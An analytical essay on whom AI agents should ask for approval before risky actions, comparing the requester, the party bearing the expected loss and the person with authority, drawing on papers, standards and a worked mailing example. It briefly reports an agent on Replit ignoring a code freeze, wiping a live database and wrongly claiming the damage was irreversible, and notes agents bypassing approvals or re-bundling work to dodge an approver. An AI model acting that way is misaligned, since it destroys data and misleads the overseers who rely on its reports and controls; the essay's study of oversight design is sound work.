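# Routing AI agents' approval requests to the party who bears the downside

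## How AI agents ask for approval, and whom they ask

AI agents are programs that use a language model to choose actions and carry them out through other software. They send messages, change files and make payments. Many ask a human for permission before taking a risky step. Designers have put much more work into deciding when to ask than into routing, the choice of whom to ask. In many systems, the request goes to whoever gave the agent the task. Requests could instead go to the party at risk, meaning the person or group with the largest expected loss from the action (the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the harm it would do them).

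Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent as a compound software system that contains one or more AI models and operates and takes actions in an environment. It acts through software called tools, which can, for example, send an email or delete a file. To use a tool, the model produces a structured request that names the tool and fills in the arguments (for an email, the recipient, subject and text). Ordinary code around the model then runs the request, and a human can step in before it does.

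A marketing employee might ask a company agent to export the customer contact table to an outside mailing service and send 40,000 discount offers. If this goes wrong, marketing could lose the goodwill of the people on its list. Finance would have to honour the discounts, including any that the agent got wrong. The customers' contact details could spread outside the company they gave them to. The customers are third parties, because they neither use the agent nor instruct it. Each of these parties has a domain, an area of resources, interests or duties that belongs to it. A domain also has a formal owner, the person responsible for it, who may not be the one harmed. For example, the engineer who runs the contact database may lose nothing personally when the contacts leak.

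### How the pause works

An approval request is a pause in which the agent shows a human a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. The requester is the person who gave the agent the task, and the approver is the person who decides on the request. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production agent systems and found this kind of approval in 15. In January 2026, Singapore's digital ministry, MDDI, announced guidance under which organisations define "significant checkpoints" for human approval (*Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*).

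OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a documentation page for developers, describes the mechanism in four steps. The developer first marks a tool as needing approval, such as the page's sample tool, which cancels customer orders. When the model calls that tool, the run records an interruption instead of executing the call, and returns the pending action and a saved state to the surrounding application. The application then approves or rejects the action. The same run resumes from the saved state, possibly much later, since the application can store that state. In the marketing case, the export would appear in the list of pending actions with the table and mailing service already filled in as arguments.

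*SemaClaw* (2026) describes a design for personal agents in which the saved request contains the tool's name, the proposed arguments and the context for the call. The user can approve, change or deny the request. If the user denies it, the agent receives the denial as a message and can look for another way to do the task. The design also separates permission requests, such as "May I export this table?", from clarifying questions, such as "Which customers should get the offer?" The marketing employee is the obvious person to answer the clarifying question, but may not be the right person to give permission for the export.

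Under the scheme in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent can work on other tasks while an approval request is pending. Once the request is approved, the system restores the suspended call with its original parameters.

An approval can become outdated before the agent acts on it, however. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture, therefore ties each approval to one exact action. The system computes a digest, a short fingerprint of the action's contents, and the approval is valid only for that digest. It can be used once and, in the lecture's sample code, expires after fifteen minutes. Just before execution, the system checks again that nothing relevant has changed. If somebody adds names to the mailing list after the approval, the digest no longer matches and the agent has to ask again. An approver's absence never counts as permission. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for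 critical decisions*, guidance for users of Amazon's cloud, calls for a timeout on unanswered requests. When it expires, the request passes to a second reviewer or to management, or the system falls back on a safe default, typically blocking the action.

In the lecture's cautionary case, from July 2025, an agent on the coding platform Replit had been told repeatedly to freeze the code. It ran a destructive command against a live database anyway, erasing records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies. The agent reported that the damage could not be undone, but a restore worked. The freeze was only an instruction, which the model could ignore, and no human saw the exact command before it ran.

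The approval mechanism works the same way no matter who answers, so a new routing rule would not require a new kind of pause. OpenAI's third step leaves the decision to the application, so a developer could send the same request to the marketing employee, a finance manager or a privacy officer.

### When to ask

Most published work concerns the trigger for the pause. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, condenses the usual answer into one rule. The agent escalates to a human if and only if at least one of these conditions holds:

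p < τ, or a ∈ I, or c > B

Here p is the probability of success and τ a confidence threshold; a is the proposed action and I the set of irreversible actions; c is the cost and B the amount the agent may spend on its own. The mailing meets the second condition because nobody can unsend 40,000 emails. The rule determines only whether to escalate and has no term for the approver. It also represents the cost c as a single number, without recording who bears it, so it treats a loss to finance the same as an equal loss to the customers.

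Deployed systems differ in which actions need approval, but their rules still don't choose the approver by who bears the downside. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform for scientific computing on which agents, by default, read logs and edit files in the user's own project folders without asking. The user must confirm writes elsewhere in their home directory and every workflow submission. The developers chose this boundary partly because an unprompted write to the wrong configuration file could change the agent's own permissions. AWS sorts actions by risk: reading needs no approval, a low-risk write needs one reviewer, and payments, deletions and external messages face stricter checks. AWS distinguishes applications in which the end user is also the approver from workflows with separate reviewer roles, but its risk tiers only set how much approval an action needs and leave the choice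 of reviewer to the organisation.

Researchers who test agents mostly hold the human constant. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a model sees a user's instruction and a proposed action and must choose whether to act, ask for the user's permission, request missing information or refuse. The test is whether the instruction sufficiently authorises the action. By that standard, the mailing could well go ahead without a question, since the employee asked for exactly this export. The test does not cover whether an employee in marketing can consent to it for everyone else. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) includes a case study in which agents choose among four suppliers and must pick the cheapest one that can meet a delivery deadline they haven't been told. The policies it compares differ in when an agent searches, works or asks, and in which question the human answers. The human is a script that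 returns the true deadline whenever it replies, so an agent cannot ask the wrong person.

*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) lists reducing repeated requests as an open challenge, and proposes that one approval should cover several tool calls when they all carry out the same decision. Such proposals are meant to limit approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they answer more requests. Approval fatigue is a good reason to ask less often, but concern about it has probably drawn effort away from deciding whom to ask.

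The survey by Wang and colleagues best shows how much more attention the field gives to how agents ask for approval than to whom they ask. They compare approval mechanisms along six dimensions: what the human approves, how finely the system divides approvals, what triggers a request, which responses the human can give, how the design limits fatigue, and how much information it shows. None of the six covers who receives the request. For other safeguards, they do record who writes an agent's policies and who labels its data as trustworthy. They seem to have taken for granted that approval requests go to the user.

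*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) includes an illustrative log from an email agent whose settings have separate fields for "when" and "who". A language model checks the agent's progress records to decide whether the "when" condition is met, and gives a reason for its decision. The "who" field contains only the word "initiator". The paper's table of sample rules covers large payments, destructive commands and emails to unfamiliar recipients, but doesn't name an approver for any of them.

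### Why the request usually goes to the requester

One source of the habit is how people define the user. Feng and colleagues define the user as the human or AI that first requests the agent's services. They describe five levels of autonomy by the role this user plays: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The approver is therefore, by definition, the requester. In the marketing example, the employee who wants the campaign out would also approve it.

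Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, call the wider pattern the single-user assumption, meaning that the assistant's information and authority revolve around one primary user. They note that standard chat formats have a single "user" role for all human input. Their scoping review covers 58 studies, published up to September 2026, of such assistants beginning to involve other people. The review cannot show how common the assumption is, because it selected studies of assistants that already had it, but it does show that the assumption causes trouble in practice. Of the 118 risks catalogued, the largest group, 31, arose in companies and other organisations. Some agents followed a person with less authority over one with more. Others bypassed a required approval, and in one study an invalid approval led to a booking. The review lists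 better choices about "whom to consult" as a direction for future work, but this refers to gathering information from colleagues, not getting their permission.

Asking the user for approval is a sensible enough default for a personal assistant. Someone who asks an agent to tidy their own files has the authority to allow it, knows the files best and bears the loss if any are deleted. The default causes problems when the authority, the knowledge and the potential loss belong to different people, as they do in the mailing.

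### Designs that choose someone else

Sending an agent's approval request to another person is technically easy, but deciding which person should receive it is hard. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a Salesforce integration that lets a team member use the workplace chat program Slack to approve or reject an agent's request for more permissions. The integration connects Slack to NVIDIA's OpenShell, which controls what the agent can reach.

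Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, specifies how to escalate a request but not how to choose who receives it. The architecture gives a control system six ways to interrupt an agent, including an operation called "escalate". This operation takes three inputs: the agent's current state, the context of the escalation and a "target authority", which may be a human, a more authorised agent or an external workflow. The system registers the pending request with that target, notifies it and suspends the agent until a response arrives. Besides answering yes or no, the target may narrow the agent's permissions or modify the action. The definition of the operation contains no procedure for computing the target authority, so an organisation could use any routing rule.

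*A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (Cheng and Cheng, 2026) treats whom to ask as a separate question from when to involve a human, what kind of involvement to ask for and which channel to use. The system would look up the person by role, responsibility or expertise when a request is made. A financial approval might go to a manager in a particular reporting line, and a compliance question to a regulatory officer.

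*A2H* (Liang, Cui et al., 2026) proposes a directory in which each person has a "human card" listing their skills, contact details and current availability. An agent searches it much as it would search for a software tool. In the paper's simulated case, an agent repairing a crashing online service needs to find the service's owner, but it searches for anyone available with the tag "kubernetes" (the software that manages the service). The search returns Bob, a senior engineer, who later approves the restart. Bob may well be the owner, but the search did not establish that, and in a larger company it could just as easily have returned a skilled engineer from another team.

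Of these designs, ZenSearch, a commercial product, has the most explicit procedure. According to its *Human Approval* documentation, when an agent decides to ask a human to approve an action, the system first tries a person the agent has named, then the on-call member of the team that owns the affected service, then the requester's manager, and finally the owners of the requester's team. For the mailing, the second step could reach whoever looks after the contact table, if the agent includes the right identifier in its request. Otherwise the request goes up marketing's own hierarchy. The order doesn't depend on what finance or the customers might lose. ZenSearch also has a separate, automatic gate for risky tool calls, which sends requests directly to team administrators and owners.

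These designs, and the habit of asking the requester, leave three serious candidates for the approver. The party at risk is whoever would bear the largest expected loss from the action. The person with authority has the recognised right to permit or forbid actions of that kind. The best judge is the person, or conceivably the machine, most likely to tell a good action from a bad one. A request is misrouted when it goes to someone other than the approver picked by the rule in use, so an experienced data engineer could be the right approver for the export if the rule picks the best judge but the wrong one if it picks the party at risk.

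Working designs already exist for routing approval requests by authority or expertise. Asking the party at risk is still a design idea, and no published product or paper appears to route requests by expected loss. Existing systems can already pause an action, specify who receives the request, and look up who owns a service. The missing part is an estimate, made before the action runs, of who stands to lose most from it.

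## The case for asking the party who would bear the loss

The missing estimate takes one line to write down. For each party i, the agent lists the ways the action could go wrong, multiplies the probability of each by what it would cost that party, and adds up the results:

Lᵢ = p₁ × cᵢ₁ + p₂ × cᵢ₂ + …

Here p₁ is the probability of one bad outcome and cᵢ₁ is the harm it does to party i, compared with what would happen if the agent did nothing. The approval request goes to whichever party has the largest L. The rule changes nothing when the requester has the most to lose, such as when an agent tidies the requester's own files.

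The sum leaves out benefits. A party that could gain a fortune and lose £500 ranks below one that would gain nothing and could lose £501. This keeps the focus on who could be hurt, but it causes the rule's worst problem, which is that the request may go to people with no reason to approve it.

### From a proposed action to an approver

The agent first has to specify the exact action, including the table, the mailing service, the 40,000 recipients and the discount. How it divides the work into actions can determine who gets the request. Junction Panel's *How to Route Human Approvals for AI Agent Work*, a guide from a company that makes software for supervising coding agents, describes an agent that updates a test, edits a shared configuration file and changes a setting on a live service, all in one run. The guide assigns each step its own approver. The marketing campaign splits similarly,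 because exporting the contact table puts customers at risk, while sending the offers mostly puts finance at risk. If the agent bundles both steps into one request, finance may never see it. An agent could therefore avoid a difficult approver by bundling the work differently, so the safest policy is to split a task wherever the party with the most to lose changes.

Next the agent lists everyone the action could hurt, including people who have never heard of the agent, and estimates what each could lose. How well an agent could do this is a separate question. The figures here are invented, only to illustrate the arithmetic.

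| Party | What goes wrong | Chance | Cost if it happens | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Annoyed recipients leave the list | 5% | £2,000 | £100 |
| Finance | The agent offers the wrong discount and the company honours it | 10% | £60,000 | £6,000 |
| Customers | Contact details leak | 1% | £20 each for 40,000 people, or £800,000 | £8,000 |

The customers have the most to lose, so the request goes to their side. Most current systems would ask the marketing employee, who has the least to lose (£100 of the £14,100 total).

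The ranking is fragile. If the chance of a leak were 0.75% instead of 1%, customers and finance would tie. The ranking also depends on counting the customers as one party. Each customer's expected loss is 20p, so if the agent treated them as 40,000 separate parties, every one of them would rank below marketing. Counting them together seems right here, because a single leak would affect them all and dividing a harm among many people doesn't reduce the total. But because the grouping affects the ranking, whoever draws up the list of parties has some power over the outcome.

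The agent then picks the approver. Nobody can ask 40,000 people for approval before a mailing goes out, so a proxy, perhaps a privacy officer, would have to answer on their behalf.

The request should show that person what their side could lose. Shi and DiFranzo (2026) warn in *When Agents Act Unwatched* that a vague confirmation leaves a human to check an action without the evidence needed to do so, and they want the prompt to show the exact effect and the remaining alternatives. For the mailing, the proxy should learn that 40,000 people's details will go to a named outside company, that the details can't be retrieved afterwards, and that the agent estimates a 1% chance of a leak and £20 of damage per person. Giving only the £8,000 average would hide the £800,000 worst case. The agent then waits for an answer.

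Junction Panel comes fairly close to this rule. Its guide recommends routing requests by risk and ownership, not to whoever is online. In practice, though, ownership determines who gets the request, while risk is used to judge how serious the action is. An action with outside effects goes to the on-call engineer or the service owner because its "impact reaches beyond the repo" (the code repository). The guide doesn't list the people affected by the action as approvers.

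### Incentives

A person who keeps the benefit of an action and passes on the loss will approve too many actions. Suppose the whole benefit of the campaign goes to marketing. The employee then gains by approving any campaign worth more than £100, because £100 is all that marketing expects to lose. They would approve a campaign worth £5,000, even though it would leave the three parties together £9,100 worse off. The employee need not be unusually selfish to do this, since they may never think about the £14,000 that the other two parties expect to lose.

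Experiments with money suggest people do behave like this. In *Risking Other People's Money*, Andersson and Holm studied a large and varied sample of people who took risks on behalf of others and had incentives to take more of them. The participants responded to the incentives "without much apparent concern for stakeholders", although personality traits softened the response in some. The researchers remark that it hardly takes "financial psychopaths" for this lack of concern to flourish. None of the participants was approving a software agent's action, so the study supports the general mechanism but can't show how strong it would be in an office.

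The same problem arose in law long before it arose in software. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) compares AI agents with human agents under agency law, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf. Agency law recognises a principal who gives instructions, an agent who carries them out, and a third party the agent deals with. Riedl and Desai argue that computer science has concentrated on the principal and the agent and neglected the third party. Their examples include bots that book restaurant tables to resell the reservations. If nobody buys a reservation, the restaurant is left with an empty table and perhaps no one to pursue for the money. If principals could generally keep the gains from their agents' deals and refuse liability for the harms, third parties would stop trusting agents, and commerce through them would almost vanish.

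That argument supports making the principal pay, but not asking the third party first. Liability is a serious alternative to the routing rule. If marketing's budget had to cover every loss from the mailing, the employee would face the full £14,100 and would be a good person to ask. Riedl and Desai also hold that an AI agent should be loyal to its principal except where that would break the law, and an agent that seeks out third parties who might refuse does not seem very loyal. But their third parties are mostly sellers and other trading partners, who can decide whether to deal with the agent at all, while the customers on the mailing list cannot.

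Liability also works only if the people harmed can find out what happened and do something about it. Shi and DiFranzo looked for ways to do this in 63 public documents: 46 research papers and 17 other sources, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks. Effects on third parties were clear in 30 of them. Only one clearly described a way to challenge an action and obtain a review or remedy, and it was about contestable AI in general and did not describe an agent. Another 28 partly described such a process. One researcher did all the coding, and the pair deliberately chose documents with plenty of technical detail. The counts therefore cover only what these documents disclose and don't measure how many companies have undocumented complaints processes.

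Even so, the gap strengthens the case for asking beforehand. In one of the paper's examples, an airline booking covers several travellers, but the agent hears from only one. Another traveller may learn of a cancellation only when it affects them, and without some record of the agent's action may not know what to challenge. Shi and DiFranzo argue that the harder an action is to repair, the more evidence and independent review it deserves before it runs.

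Sending the request to the party with the most to lose doesn't fix incentives completely. In the mailing, the improvement is large, because the customers bear about 57% of the total expected loss and marketing bears 0.7%. But the customers have no reason to care about finance's £6,000 loss, and might even welcome it, since they would gain if the agent mistakenly offered 50% off instead of 15%.

### Consent

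Asking the party who would bear the loss should lead to better decisions because that party has better incentives. The argument from consent is that people have a claim to be asked before others put them at risk, even if the requester always decided wisely.

In *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, the philosopher Hansson (2018) sorts the people concerned with a risk into three roles: those exposed to it, those who benefit from it and those who decide about it. One person can hold several roles, and the method looks for combinations that are ethically problematic. The mailing seems to involve one, since the marketing employee both benefits and decides, while the customers carry most of the risk and have no part in the decision. Sending the request to the customers would let the people exposed to the risk decide about it.

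In *Seven Myths of Risk*, Hansson (2000) argues that it matters who bears a risk, even when the total benefits outweigh the total risks. He imagines a polluting factory in Sweden whose economic benefits to the whole population exceed its total health risks. The neighbours bear all of the health risk and receive a much smaller share of the benefits. He also notes that mainstream economics, unlike risk analysis, doesn't let one person's gain outweigh another's loss. Rich people can object to a transfer of their wealth to a poor woman, yet risk analysis lets them expose her to danger against her will if they gain enough from it.

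Hansson starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk of harm through other people's actions. A prima facie right holds unless something overrides it. Anyone who wants to impose a risk on "Ms Smith" must therefore justify exposing her in particular, not just show that the risk is acceptable in the abstract.

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, gives a harsher case. Gas is leaking in a chemical factory, and only one available repairman can fix it. If he goes in, he has a 90% chance of dying in an explosion. Letting the gas out instead would give each of 10,000 people nearby a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying. Sending the repairman means 0.9 expected deaths and venting the gas means 10, so anyone who minimises expected deaths would send him. Hansson argues that a rational person could refuse, to avoid treating one man unfairly. The routing rule uses the same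 arithmetic, but only to decide whom to ask. If the plan is to send the repairman, the rule picks him as the person to ask and leaves open whether he should go, so it avoids part of Hansson's criticism of expected values.

Even if an agent can estimate everyone's losses, it has reason to ask the party who would bear them rather than subtract them from the benefits and decide alone. Jonker (2020), in *Risk and asymmetry in development ethics*, gives a good example. Someone needs to get through a neighbour's front door to save a person from choking. Kicking the door down destroys it. Using explosives might do no more damage on average, but brings a small chance of burning down the whole house. The neighbour can reasonably care about that difference even though the averages match.

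People vary in how much such worst cases bother them, and Jonker gives three reasons why a decision-maker can't reliably judge this from outside. The same preferences can be interpreted in several ways, a person's attitude to risk varies across areas of life, and some decisions change the attitudes of the people they affect. Under Jonker's Participation Principle, those affected by a risky decision should therefore take part in making it.

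The same reasoning counts against the formula. A 10% chance of losing £60,000 and a 60% chance of losing £10,000 both have an expected loss of £6,000, but a small firm might survive only the smaller loss. One of the 40,000 customers might be hiding from a violent former partner, and £20 bears little relation to the harm that person would suffer if their address leaked. Jonker proposes a "Vulnerability Veto" for cases where affected people can't take part, which requires decision-makers to be risk-averse about losses to the most vulnerable. A routing rule could similarly give extra weight to ruinous losses, though this would complicate the calculation.

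Asking has its own weakness when the two sides are unequal. Jonker notes that people dealing with an institution that has far more resources have an incentive to sound less worried about risk than they are. A freelancer who depends on a company for work might approve its agent's request for the same reason.

Political philosophers debate who should have a say in collective decisions, which is a similar question on a larger scale. Under the all-affected principle, which Fung and Gray (2024) discuss in *The All-Affected Principle*, everyone a decision affects should be able to influence it. Goodin (2011) holds in *Democratically Binding* that in an ideal world there need be no limit on who gets a vote, though there should be limits on what they can vote about.

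The classic rival to the all-affected principle is the all-subjected principle, which gives the vote to people who are subject to the law in question. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) reconstruct the most credible version of it, still find serious difficulties, and suggest treating it as a subset of the all-affected principle. The difference matters for the customers, because the company's mailing can hurt them even though they are not subject to its internal rules.

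The all-affected principle supports giving the customers a voice, but not the only voice, because finance and marketing are affected too. If influence followed expected loss, the customers would have about 57% of it, finance 43% and marketing less than 1%. Asking only the party with the largest expected loss is a practical way to get the yes or no an agent needs, but the principle gives no reason to ignore finance's share.

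### Precedents from engineering

MIL-STD-882E, the US Defense Department's 2012 standard for system safety, requires something close to consent from the party at risk. AcqNotes' *Element 7 "Accept risk and document"* reproduces the text. Before a system exposes people, equipment or the environment to a known hazard, the appropriate authority must accept the risk. A "user representative" takes part throughout the system's life and must give "formal concurrence" before the authority accepts any risk rated Serious or High. The users include the operators and maintainers who will work with the system, so people close to the danger can stop a decision they find unacceptable. If accident reports later show that a hazard is worse than expected, the authority must also accept the revised risk.

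Here the exposed side can block a risk but can't accept it alone. The arrangement also relies on the fact that people who use military equipment are often the people it might injure. In the mailing, the agent's user is the marketing employee, so a user representative would not speak for the exposed side. The standard deals with hazards that experts can study at length, while an agent may need an answer about one action within hours.

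NASA's *Agency Risk Management Procedural Requirements* (2022) puts more weight on having one accountable person. It makes a single individual, not a committee, responsible for each decision to accept a risk. Project managers answer for risks to their projects, and the directors of NASA's centres answer for institutional activities there. A note recommends, but does not require, that centre directors coordinate with stakeholders elsewhere in the agency whom their decisions may affect.

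The directive also covers institutional risks that can affect a project team but are outside its control. When such a risk threatens its work, the team may need the centre's managers to help escalate it. These provisions give affected colleagues a way to be heard but leave the decision with someone in charge, so they support consulting the party at risk more than they support letting that party decide.

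### The veto objection

If the campaign is worth £20,000 to the company before any losses, it is still worth £5,900 after the £14,100 of expected losses. But a proxy who considers only the customers' side sees an expected loss of £8,000 with nothing in return, and rejects it. Because each counts only some of the gains and losses, the marketing employee would approve too much and the customers' proxy too little.

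Hansson, whose work provides much of the support for the consent argument, acknowledges that requiring everyone to agree to every risk would produce "a society of stalemates". In Hansson's example, a resident could stop other people from driving in town, and a driver could stop the resident from heating a house with coal.

The company could pay for approval. It could give the customers £8,000, or 20p each, and still keep £5,900, or it could promise everyone £20 if their details leak. But £5,900 is less than 15p per customer, so even modest administrative costs would use up the gain. A proxy who knew the company's figures could also hold out for up to £13,900, which is what the campaign is worth after marketing's and finance's own expected losses. A payment of £20 would do nothing to compensate the customer in hiding. And if the money went to the proxy instead of the customers, the approver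 would again benefit while others bore the loss.

A threshold would at least reduce the number of vetoes. The agent might consult the party at risk only when the expected loss exceeds £1,000, much as the military standard requires the user representative's concurrence only for Serious and High risks. Small matters could then proceed without consultation, but the mailing, with an expected loss of £8,000, would still have to go to the customers. If the threshold applied to each person instead, each customer's 20p would fall under any sensible limit and the customers would lose their say. A requester could also avoid the threshold by splitting the work, since 100 mailings with an expected loss of £80 each add up to the same £8,000.

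Hansson's deeper objection comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. A theory in which stealing a penny violates the owner's rights has no principled threshold below which a probability of harm is too small to count. An organisation can still choose a threshold for convenience, but the organisation choosing it is often the one that benefits.

Showing the approver the benefit as well as the loss works better when the approver shares in the benefit. A finance manager facing a £6,000 risk works for the company that stands to gain £20,000, and may well agree. If 2,000 of the customers used the offer and saved £5 each, the customers as a group would save £10,000, more than their expected loss. But the other 38,000 would still bear a risk without benefiting, and Hansson rejects adding up different people's losses and savings in this way. An approver with no share in the benefit could easily become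 less willing to accept the risk after learning that strangers will make £20,000 from it.

A defender of consent can also deny that the veto is a fault. If the customers have a right not to be exposed to the risk, they don't have to accept it because somebody else would gain £20,000. Asking them would be a formality if they could refuse only when refusal was efficient. This argument seems right for the repairman, who is one identifiable person facing a likely death. It is much less convincing for an expected loss of 20p, and Hansson doesn't defend a general veto.

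Hansson reaches his position by testing a series of rules. Allowing any risk whose benefit to someone outweighs it is too permissive, because some people could benefit from risks that others bear. Requiring that the benefit go to the exposed person is too strict, and would probably ban cars. Letting people exchange identical risks solves that case, since everyone may drive and everyone accepts the risk from traffic. But this rule still excludes less direct exchanges, such as when people who live near two different factories each use the other factory's products. He therefore allows risks that are part of a social system of risk-taking that works to the exposed person's advantage. He also requires the system to be equitable, since otherwise it could include a lower class that does all the dangerous work and ends up only marginally better off than outside society.

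Under that final rule, the company would owe the customers an arrangement that benefits them and gives them a fair share of what it produces, but not a veto over each mailing. A standing agreement about which outside firms may receive the contact table, and who pays if it leaks, would come closer to this than asking them to approve each campaign.

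## The case for asking the person with authority

Only someone with the authority to do so can make a standing agreement about the contact table. The customers can say which outside firms they would trust with their details, but they can't sign a contract for the company. Neither can the marketing employee, unless the company has given that employee the power to do so. If approval is the exercise of a recognised right, an agent should send its request to whoever has the right to permit that kind of action, regardless of what that person stands to lose.

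Organisations usually give the right to approve an action to whoever holds a certain role or owns the resource involved. Under role-based routing, any discount costing more than £5,000 might need a finance manager's approval. Under ownership-based routing, any request to export data from the contact table goes to the table's owner. A company can also combine the two, for example by letting the owner approve exports within the company and requiring a privacy officer's approval for exports to outsiders.

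### Why a loss gives no right to decide

Many people lose from decisions they have no right to make. A salesperson may lose a bonus when the company drops a product, and a supplier may lose its biggest contract, but neither can approve or forbid the change on the company's behalf. Their loss may entitle them to a warning or compensation. A customer might gladly approve a 50% discount, but the approval would have no authority because the money belongs to the company.

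Authority is also more practical to use because an organisation can record it before any agent starts work. A record might name the table, the kinds of export covered and the person who may permit them. Software can check the approver against that record before running the action, and an auditor can repeat the check later. Nobody can check an expected loss this way. In the mailing, the choice between finance and the customers depends on the estimated chance of a leak, and no register contains the true figure. Under the authority rule, a new estimate doesn't change who gets the request.

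Asking the person with authority also makes it harder for a requester to avoid a difficult approver by bundling the work differently. If the right to approve is tied to a table, and the software checks each use of that table, an export needs the owner's approval even when it is one step in a much larger task.

Finally, asking the person with authority makes someone accountable for the decision. An approver who holds a role can be asked to explain a bad approval, and the employer can take the role away. NASA's insistence on a single accountable individual for each accepted risk serves the same purpose. Customers who approve a mailing don't have to explain themselves to anyone and have no role to lose. All of this assumes that the record of who has authority is correct, and ownership records do go out of date.

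### Why organisations separate risk from control

The best-known argument for letting someone other than the risk-bearer decide comes from economics. In *Separation of Ownership and Control*, Fama and Jensen (1983) asked why so many large organisations survive when the people who run them bear little of the residual risk. They use the term to mean, roughly, the uncertainty in what an organisation has left after paying everyone it promised a fixed amount. In a public company, the shareholders bear this risk.

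Fama and Jensen divide a decision into four steps: initiation (proposing an action), ratification (approving it), implementation (carrying it out) and monitoring (checking and rewarding performance). They call initiation and implementation "decision management", and ratification and monitoring "decision control". They argue that where the people who manage decisions bear little of the residual risk, the organisations that survive tend to give decision control to others. A public company, for example, gives it to a board of directors. Where the same few people both manage and control decisions, as in a small family firm, they tend to bear the residual risk too.

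An approval request is a form of ratification. In the mailing, the marketing employee initiates the campaign and the agent implements it. If the agent asks the employee for approval, the same person initiates and ratifies the campaign, even though marketing bears almost none of the expected loss. Fama and Jensen's argument counts against that arrangement. It also explains why asking the requester works well when someone is tidying their own files, since that person is in the same position as the owner of the family firm.

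But the argument doesn't support sending the request to the people who bear the risk. Shareholders are numerous, so involving them all in every decision would be expensive, and many know little about the business. Separating decision-making from risk-bearing lets a company choose managers for their skill, while investors spread their money over many companies and so care less about a disaster at any one of them. The approver therefore needn't bear the loss. It matters more that the approver didn't propose the action and that somebody monitors the approver. In public companies, Fama and Jensen point to hierarchies in which each level ratifies and monitors the work of the level below, to outside directors with reputations to protect, and to the threat of a takeover.

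This supports asking the finance manager about the discounts, because the manager works within such a hierarchy and the shareholders bear the loss. It gives much weaker support for letting the company decide about the customers' data. Shareholders chose their risk, receive the gains as well as the losses, and can vote or sell. The customers may have agreed to join a mailing list, but they don't share in the campaign's profits and can't sell their exposure to a leak. The people monitoring the company's decisions may never count the customers' losses. Fama and Jensen were comparing whole organisations, so applying their work to a single request from a software agent is an argument by analogy.

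### Recording who may approve what

To follow authority, an agent needs a precise description of it. *AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) gives each participant in a system, human or machine, an "authority signature". The signature lists the operations the participant may perform, the binding decisions it may make, the resources these cover, and any approvals they depend on. In the paper's banking example, a case handler may request a compensation payment but not make it, and a payment reviewer may approve the request. In the mailing, the agent's signature would let it request an export, and the table owner's would let the owner approve one.

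AuthorityLens then looks for the smallest groups that can bring about an outcome. The smallest group has one member if the case handler can pay the client directly, and two if the reviewer has to agree. An approval step therefore divides authority only if the agent can't get the same result alone in some other way.

Chen and colleagues applied this test to 13 configurations of three coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as deleting a file outside the agent's workspace or reading a credentials file. In the two modes of OpenAI's Codex that include approvals, the system could bring about 597 of the outcomes, but 279 of those needed a second participant. In Full Access mode, the agent could bring about all 599 alone. Approval in Codex therefore restrained the agent but barely changed what the whole system could do.

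OpenCode, another coding agent, has a Build mode and a more restricted Plan mode. Plan blocks the main agent's ordinary file edits but leaves it other ways to make the same changes. OpenCode could produce the same 537 outcomes in either mode, and none of them needed the user's approval. Similarly, a company with a perfect record of who may approve exports would gain little if its agent could copy the contact table by another route.

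The designers of these products decide in advance who approves an action. Codex's "Ask for approval" setting sends requests to the user, while "Approve for me" sends them to a reviewing language model called the Guardian. Google's Gemini CLI can add a model reviewer to any confirmation the user must give. In both products, the setting determines who reviews the action, and the agent doesn't work out who could be harmed. ZenSearch's search for an on-call engineer is more flexible but still depends on an earlier decision about which team owns the service.

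Fixing the approver at design time makes the arrangement easy to inspect, but the designer has to foresee which actions will need someone else's approval. An agent set to always ask the user will ask the marketing employee to approve both the wording of an email and the export of 40,000 people's details. AuthorityLens wouldn't detect this problem, because it counts how many participants an outcome needs and doesn't check whether the reviewer is independent or pays attention.

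### Testing whether models respect authority

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, introduced Muses-Bench, a set of tests in which one agent serves several users who may want different things. They describe the agent's problem as choosing the action a that gives the largest value of

Σ wᵢ × Uᵢ(a; Cᵢ, pᵢ), subject to a ∈ F

Here Uᵢ measures how well the action serves user i, given that user's private information Cᵢ and authority pᵢ. The weight wᵢ is the priority somebody outside the model has assigned to the user. F is the set of permitted actions. It excludes actions that satisfy a junior user's request over a senior user's conflicting request, and actions that reveal information to a user who lacks permission to see it.

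Like the expected-loss sum, the formula adds up effects on different people, but two differences matter for the mailing. The formula covers only the agent's users, so it leaves out the customers. It also treats precedence as a fixed limit on what the agent may do, so no loss to a junior user, however large, can outweigh a senior user's conflicting instruction.

Each simulated user has an authority level from 1 to 10. Chief executives are at 9 or 10, vice-presidents at 8, managers and team leads at 6, senior engineers at 4, junior staff at 2 and interns at 1. A marketing manager would outrank the senior engineer who owns the contact table, and could have the export go ahead despite the engineer's objection. A single scale is a poor model of authority in a company where different people control different things. Yang and colleagues call the hierarchy a benchmark parameter, "not a recommendation",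 and want real systems to base authority on explicit, auditable policy covering matters such as ownership, delegation and consent.

In the instruction-conflict test, a chief executive might tell the agent to halt development of a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue development and post updates to a personal blog. The agent has to list which instructions it accepts and which it refuses. The test has 304 such scenarios, each with two to ten users. The score, F₁, is twice the number of correctly accepted instructions, divided by the sum of the number the agent accepted and the number it should have accepted. If only two instructions are valid and the agent accepts both plus an invalid one, it scores 4/5, or 80%. A second measure, on separate scenarios, is the share of checkable requirements, such as a word limit, that the agent's response meets.

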